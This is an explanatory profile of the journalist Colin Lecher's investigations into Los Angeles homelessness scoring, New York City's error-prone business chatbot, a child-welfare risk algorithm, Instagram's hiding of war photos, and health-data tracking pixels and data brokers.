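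When a flat became free, staff known as matchers looked for someone who met the building's requirements, such as being a veteran. They started with people who scored 17, 16 or 15 and worked down. Case managers could ask for an exception, and a nonprofit did so for a terminally ill cancer patient who might have scored low after only a short time homeless. One matcher said some case managers gave nearly everybody 17 because they knew it led to housing. The people being scored were not supposed to know any of this, and the instructions read "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS," according to The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023).

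Lecher and Varner analysed 139,931 surveys taken between January 2016 and October 2022, excluding those for families. They recalculated every score from the answers, and their totals matched LAHSA's 98.9 percent of the time. In 2021, 39 percent of White adults scored high enough for the top priority group, compared with 35 percent of Latino and 33 percent of Black adults. The gap was far wider on the survey designed for people under 25, where 67 percent of White, 56 percent of Latino and 46 percent of Black respondents reached the top group.

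The gaps narrowed only slightly when the reporters adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, year and part of the city. Black adults received points less often than White adults on every component. The largest difference was on drug and alcohol use, where 24 percent of Black adults and 35 percent of White adults received the point.

To tell whether Black people scored lower because they were less vulnerable, researchers need to know what happened to people after the survey. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that the survey was about as good as a coin toss at predicting who would die, go to jail or end up in hospital. He thought Black people might be less willing to describe their dealings with doctors and police, perhaps because the questions carried a stigma. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter on skid row, scored too low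 at first. She later described her drinking and mental health to a case manager she trusted more, scored higher and, about a year afterwards, moved into a studio flat.

LAHSA acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" but said they had not affected who got housing. A 2018 agency report partly supports that claim, since Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes, although Latino people were slightly underrepresented. The reporters could not settle the question because LAHSA's data recorded only each person's latest status, and "permanently housed" could include people who had found a home on their own. Scores did appear to matter, as more than 33 percent of adults who scored 17 were waiting to move into housing they had been matched with, compared with fewer than 9 percent of those who scored 11, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness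 Scoring System* (2023).

The Markup published the code and a cleaned version of the data, but withheld the raw file because it contained personal answers. It also published *Journalists: Investigate Homeless Vulnerability Scoring in Your City* (2023), a guide for reporters elsewhere. The guide advises them to find blank copies of the survey before filing a request, to follow up as questions arise, and to ask the people who use the scores every day what the data means. It also lists the fields to request, including the survey version. Reporters could repeat the work in many places, since more than a quarter of the roughly 400 regional bodies that coordinate homelessness services in the United States had reported using the VI-SPDAT, according to USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023). The Markup (2024) announced that the investigation had won a 2024 Sigma Award for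 data journalism and that the judges had praised its method as a guide others could follow.

### What replaced the Los Angeles survey

Shortly after the investigation, the Los Angeles City Council unanimously passed a motion by Nithya Raman, who chaired its housing and homelessness committee. The motion cited the article and gave LAHSA until April 2023 to produce a reform plan. Raman said the reporting had "absolutely" spurred the council to act. A year later, LAHSA had still not produced the plan, but it had made the score less important. Anyone scoring eight or more could now get priority, depending on other factors, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

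In November 2023, researchers from the University of Southern California and the University of California, Los Angeles, reported a test that Lecher and Varner could not run. They compared scores with later events such as jail and death, and concluded that the survey favoured White people and was "not much more accurate than a random guess". They proposed dropping some questions and rewording others, for instance to assure people that answering yes would not lead to punishment. Their work with LAHSA on a better survey began in 2019, well before The Markup's story.

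A revised 19-question survey, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, has since replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults. The county was training staff to use it in April 2026, according to LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). The new survey does not cover young people, for whom The Markup had found the widest gaps.

LAHSA has lost much of its role, for reasons beyond the scores. Gerda (2026) reported in *LA County takes control of its homeless spending from LAHSA* that Los Angeles County took back control of its homelessness spending in July 2026, after audits found that LAHSA had failed to oversee the money properly. In October the region's homelessness coordinating body voted to put the county in charge of data as well, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026). A reporter who wants to check whether the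 new survey is fairer will probably have to request the records from the county.

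## What has he reported on AI and personal data since 2024?

Lecher's largest projects up to 2023 depended on government bodies handing over rules or data. Since then he has more often reported on systems that outsiders can test, by typing questions into a chatbot or checking what data a website sends out. Tomas Apodaca, a journalism engineer at CalMatters and The Markup, co-wrote three of the main privacy stories.

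### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched a chatbot for business owners on MyCity, New York City's new website for public services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. The chatbot composed a new answer each time, so two people asking the same question could get different replies.

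Lecher's first story about it appeared on 29 March 2024. The City co-published it, as did another nonprofit newsroom, Documented, according to a reprint, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). The Markup tested the bot with questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might ask, and compared the answers with the law:

- The bot answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. State labour law forbids employers to demand, accept or keep any part of a tip, as Boing Boing (2024) pointed out.
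- It answered that landlords did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Turning people away over a lawful source of income has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions, according to Quartz.
- It answered that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

City officials had praised the bot weeks earlier. At a panel in March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said it had "garnered trust". He cited an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said this could not happen to government.

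After the story, Adams said that his staff would fix the problems and that New York would have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the online map service MapQuest in its early, unreliable days. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

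The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer. In March 2025 it extended the bot to general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot still gave inconsistent answers. When asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the bot first replied that it had no information, then answered the identical question in detail.

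The technology office said that more than 95 percent of the bot's answers were accurate. The auditors replied that the office had left out some of the questions people asked, and that counting them all put accuracy between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. At those rates, between one question in 14 and one in seven did not get an accurate answer, which is a lot for a service that explains legal duties. The auditors' figures on user satisfaction are weaker evidence. Of the 70 people who rated an answer that July and August, 50 were unhappy with it, but users had asked more than 2,200 questions and most gave no rating.

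Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams, announced in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot. Speaking about how he might close a $12 billion budget gap, he called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. He presented it as an example of careless spending and said that ending it would not solve the budget problem. The bot's running costs were unclear, though building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

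Mamdani's spokesperson, Dora Pekec, said that a member of his transition team had seen the reporting by The Markup and The City and suggested that cutting the bot could save money. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), which Lecher wrote with Katie Honan.

### How the city picks child-welfare cases for review

In The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), Lecher reported that New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, has used an algorithm since 2018 to help choose which cases get an extra internal review. ACS opens tens of thousands of cases a year and can give only 200 or 300 a month this review. It had mentioned the tool briefly in the city's yearly lists of automated tools, but several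 lawyers and parents first heard of it from The Markup. The agency's internal technical audit was obtained through a public records request.

The software scores each family on 279 variables, looking for similarities to cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child came to severe harm. The variables include:

- the family's neighbourhood
- the mother's age
- the number of siblings and their ages
- the caretaker's physical and mental health
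- past dealings with ACS, including earlier injuries to a child
- the number of calls the agency has received about the child, and how many minutes they lasted

A high score sends the case to a team of specialists. A senior specialist may meet the investigators and tell them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's family court lawyers. ACS does not tell the family, their lawyer or the caseworker that the algorithm flagged the case.

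The agency's auditors concluded that the algorithm predicted harm in past cases better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one. They also wrote that its predictions were "more likely to be incorrect than correct". Both can be true because severe harm is rare. Suppose ACS opens 40,000 cases in a year, 100 of them end in severe harm, and it has time to review 3,000. A random selection would include seven or eight of the 100. An algorithm that caught 60 would be about eight times better, but 2,940 of the 3,000 families it flagged would not go on to severely harm a child.

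Critics mainly object that the algorithm learned from a system that already watched some families more than others. Black families in the city are seven times as likely as White families to be reported to ACS, and 13 times as likely to have a child removed. The algorithm does not use race, but the auditors acknowledged that geography could partly stand in for it and that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases". Joyce McMillan, who runs the advocacy group Just Making A Change for Families, asked whether her neighbourhood alone made her more likely to be neglectful. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Flatbush, went through two investigations that ACS found baseless. She blamed the reports on an ex-boyfriend and a disgruntled business partner. Since calls count towards the score, a malicious report could work against a family later.

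Marisa Kaufman, a spokesperson for ACS, said that no predictive tool was entirely free from bias. She said that the agency combined recent and older data to limit the influence of historical patterns, and checked whether the tool performed similarly across racial groups. She added that staff make every decision about a family and that few cases end in removal. But ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes how cases turn out, and Kaufman said that an experiment to test this was not feasible. So nobody knows whether the reviews protect children or lead to more removals.

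The story opens with Karlena Hamblin, a mother in Brooklyn who grew up in foster care and lives under ACS supervision. She suspects that the algorithm played a part in her case but will probably never find out, so her account shows only what scrutiny by the agency is like.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, discussed the findings in June 2025 and wrote that the algorithm operated "in complete secrecy". That overstates the secrecy, given the entries in the city's lists. Defector, which credited The Markup with revealing the 279 variables, later reported that ACS saw no need for public oversight because the algorithms only put cases in order for staff to review.

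### Images of war on Instagram

After the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, hundreds of Instagram users complained that the platform was hiding posts that supported Palestinians. The Markup published an investigation of these complaints in February 2024. A large team worked on it. The newsroom's author pages list it under Lecher, Apodaca and the operations manager, but don't give each person's role.

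Meta, which owns Instagram, restricts large-scale automated testing, so the team created 70 accounts and ran them by hand. They invented a hashtag that nobody else was using, posted photos with it, and checked several times a day which ones appeared on the hashtag's page. The war photos showed tanks, soldiers and ruined buildings, but no casualties or people in distress.

After two rounds, only nine of 29 war photos had ever appeared, compared with 158 of 172 other posts. Instagram had therefore hidden 69 percent of the war photos and about 8 percent of the rest, so the team calculated that war photos were 8.5 times more likely to be hidden. Instagram did not notify the accounts. The team also saw it delete captions and hide comments from everyone except the commenter.

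The Markup's tests did not confirm that Instagram favoured one side, according to *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024). Ten accounts followed and reposted Israeli sources, nearly as many did the same with Palestinian sources, and both groups' everyday photos stayed equally visible. The team warned that a few new accounts could not represent millions of users, and it did not test for statistical significance because the posts were not independent of one another. Still, the gap in visibility between war photos and other photos is too wide to attribute easily to chance.

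Meta declined to explain why the war photos were less visible. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the company had made mistakes in a fast-moving conflict but denied that it had deliberately suppressed any particular voice. She blamed a worldwide bug, since fixed, for an earlier drop in views of Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts. Meta also admitted wrongly removing a Story by Nabeel Shah, a user who had shared casualty figures. It said it had restored the post, but Shah could not find it in his archive, according to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024).

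### Tracking pixels and health insurance

A tracking pixel is code that a website's owner adds to its pages. The code usually comes from a company that sells advertising, such as Meta, TikTok or LinkedIn. When someone opens a page, the code runs in their browser and sends the company the page's address and an ID that the company may be able to match to a social media account. It often also sends details of what the visitor clicked or selected. The website's owner can then advertise to the same person elsewhere.

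When a woman shopping for health insurance ticks a box to say she is pregnant, the pixel may send that choice to the advertising company before she has given her name. Reporters can detect this by filling in the form themselves and reading the data their browser sends, but they can't see what the company does with it afterwards.

In 2022 The Markup revealed that the US Department of Education was sending Facebook personal information about students who applied online for financial aid. The department stopped the sharing. Two members of Congress questioned it, and two advocacy groups sued for more information. Lecher later covered the advocates' demands for answers. Another story on The Markup's list of his work reported that more than 200 lenders were sharing sensitive data with Facebook.

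In 2025, he and Apodaca reported on Covered California, the website where residents buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. They had scanned more than 200 California government websites with Blacklight, The Markup's tool for detecting trackers, and found an average of three trackers per site. Covered California had more than 60. It was sending LinkedIn the answers visitors gave about whether they were pregnant, blind, transgender or possible victims of domestic abuse, according to The Markup's *How California sent residents’ personal health data to LinkedIn* (2025).

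Covered California said the LinkedIn campaign began in February 2024. The trackers were removed in early April 2025, before the story ran, which officials attributed to a change of marketing agency. They also said they had turned off all advertising trackers after learning of the problem, so the reporters' questions probably had some effect. The exchange's review found that the trackers had also collected first names and the last four digits of Social Security numbers, according to AIS Health's *Covered California Says It Accidentally Shared Sensitive Info With LinkedIn* (2025). LinkedIn replied that it bans its tracker from pages that collect sensitive data and does not let advertisers target people based on such data. A lawsuit followed, and lawmakers cited the investigation when they raised the matter.

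In June 2025, Lecher and Apodaca (2025) reported similar sharing by four more states' exchanges. Nevada's exchange sent LinkedIn and Snapchat the names of prescription drugs that visitors entered, and Massachusetts's sent LinkedIn their answers about pregnancy and disability. Maine's and Rhode Island's sent prescriptions, dosages and doctors' names to Google. After the reporters contacted the exchanges, Nevada stopped sending data to Snapchat and Massachusetts stopped sending it to LinkedIn, according to Great Basin Sun's *Nevada healthcare exchange caught sharing personal health data with Big Tech*.

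Almost all of the 20 state-run health exchanges still had advertising trackers in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Health Sites Send Private Data to Big Tech* (2026). Washington's exchange was sending applicants' answers about sex and citizenship to TikTok. Tech Brew (2026) noted that Rhode Island was again among the exchanges that Bloomberg's reporters singled out.

### Data brokers' hidden pages

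Data brokers collect and sell personal information, mostly about people who have never heard of them. California requires them to register and give residents a way to request deletion of their data. In August 2025 Lecher and Apodaca, in partnership with *Wired*, reported that some brokers made their deletion pages hard to find. They checked the websites of all 499 registered brokers and found that 35 used "no-index" code, which instructs search engines to leave a page out of their results.

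Most of the companies that replied called the code an oversight. Two said they had added it to prevent spam. One broker, Telesign, didn't link to its deletion form from its homepage, so consumers had to read about 7,000 words into its privacy policy to find a link, according to The Markup's *We caught companies making it harder to delete your personal data online* (2025). The head of California's privacy agency said his staff had reproduced the findings.

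Twelve of the 35 brokers soon removed the code hiding their pages. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire then wrote to five of the largest offenders, citing the investigation, and all five eventually made their pages visible. By May 2026 only eight of the 35 were still hiding them, according to The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026). One of those eight, Fideo, said it wanted people to start from its homepage, where they would find instructions. The count slightly overstates the improvement, because one company had stopped hiding its page but the page was broken. A visible page also doesn't prove that a broker deletes anything. California has since opened a tool called DROP that sends one deletion request to every registered broker, and The Markup asked readers to help check whether the companies comply.

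### Doctoralia and Lecher's editors

Lecher and Aline Melo of Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative nonprofit, investigated Doctoralia, a site where patients in Latin America and Europe search for doctors and book appointments. When a visitor in São Paulo booked an appointment, the site sent Google the doctor's name and the appointment's date and time, according to The Markup's *How TikTok and Google ended up with information about doctors’ appointments* (2026). Similar data about patients in Colombia and Mexico went to LinkedIn and TikTok. The data did not include patients' names, but it often carried an ID that could link a visitor to a social media profile. A booking with a fertility doctor or a cancer specialist can suggest why someone needs care.

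Within a month, Doctoralia had removed the trackers or changed them to stop collecting personal information. Its parent company, DocPlanner, confirmed that it had made changes after a review prompted by the article, but said the review had found no concerns about users' privacy.

The credits for that follow-up, The Markup's *World’s largest health appointment platform dumps its web trackers after Markup investigation* (2026), list Lecher as the reporter and Ryan Tate and Adam Ashton as editors. Tate was previously deputy editor and technology editor at The Intercept, an investigative news site. His page at The Markup lists many of the same stories as Lecher's, most likely because he edited them. The child-welfare story is listed on the page of Ko Bragg, a writer and editor who may have edited it.

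### Late 2026

Lecher's most recent work focuses on personal data. For one story, consumers asked a major data broker for their files, which contained estimates of how fat they were, how much they drank and how likely they were to have a mammogram. A companion guide explains who buys such profiles and how readers can see their own. He has also reported researchers' findings that Google, Facebook and Microsoft ignore privacy controls required by California law, and compared the state's protections for children's data with those abroad. For CalMatters, he covered a proposed settlement in which Meta would pay California more than $2 billion. The settlement was part of a 47-state case over social media addiction that had gone to trial in Oakland the week before.
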